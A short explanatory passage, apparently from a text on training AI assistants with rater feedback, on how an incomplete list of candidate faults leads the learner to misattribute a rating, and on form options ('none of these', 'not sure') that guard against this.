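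An incomplete candidate list causes the same problem. Suppose the ibuprofen assistant gives a reply whose only listed fault is a swearword, but the rater marks it "bad" because it recommends ibuprofen to somebody with a stomach ulcer. The learner has only one candidate, so it attributes the mark to the swearing and doesn't ask the rater to name the broken rule. To catch such errors, the trainer can also request names for a small random sample of cases that seem clear. The form should include "none of these" for harms missing from the list. It should also include "not sure", because false names did much more damage than missing ones when Li and colleagues corrupted TRACE's feedback.
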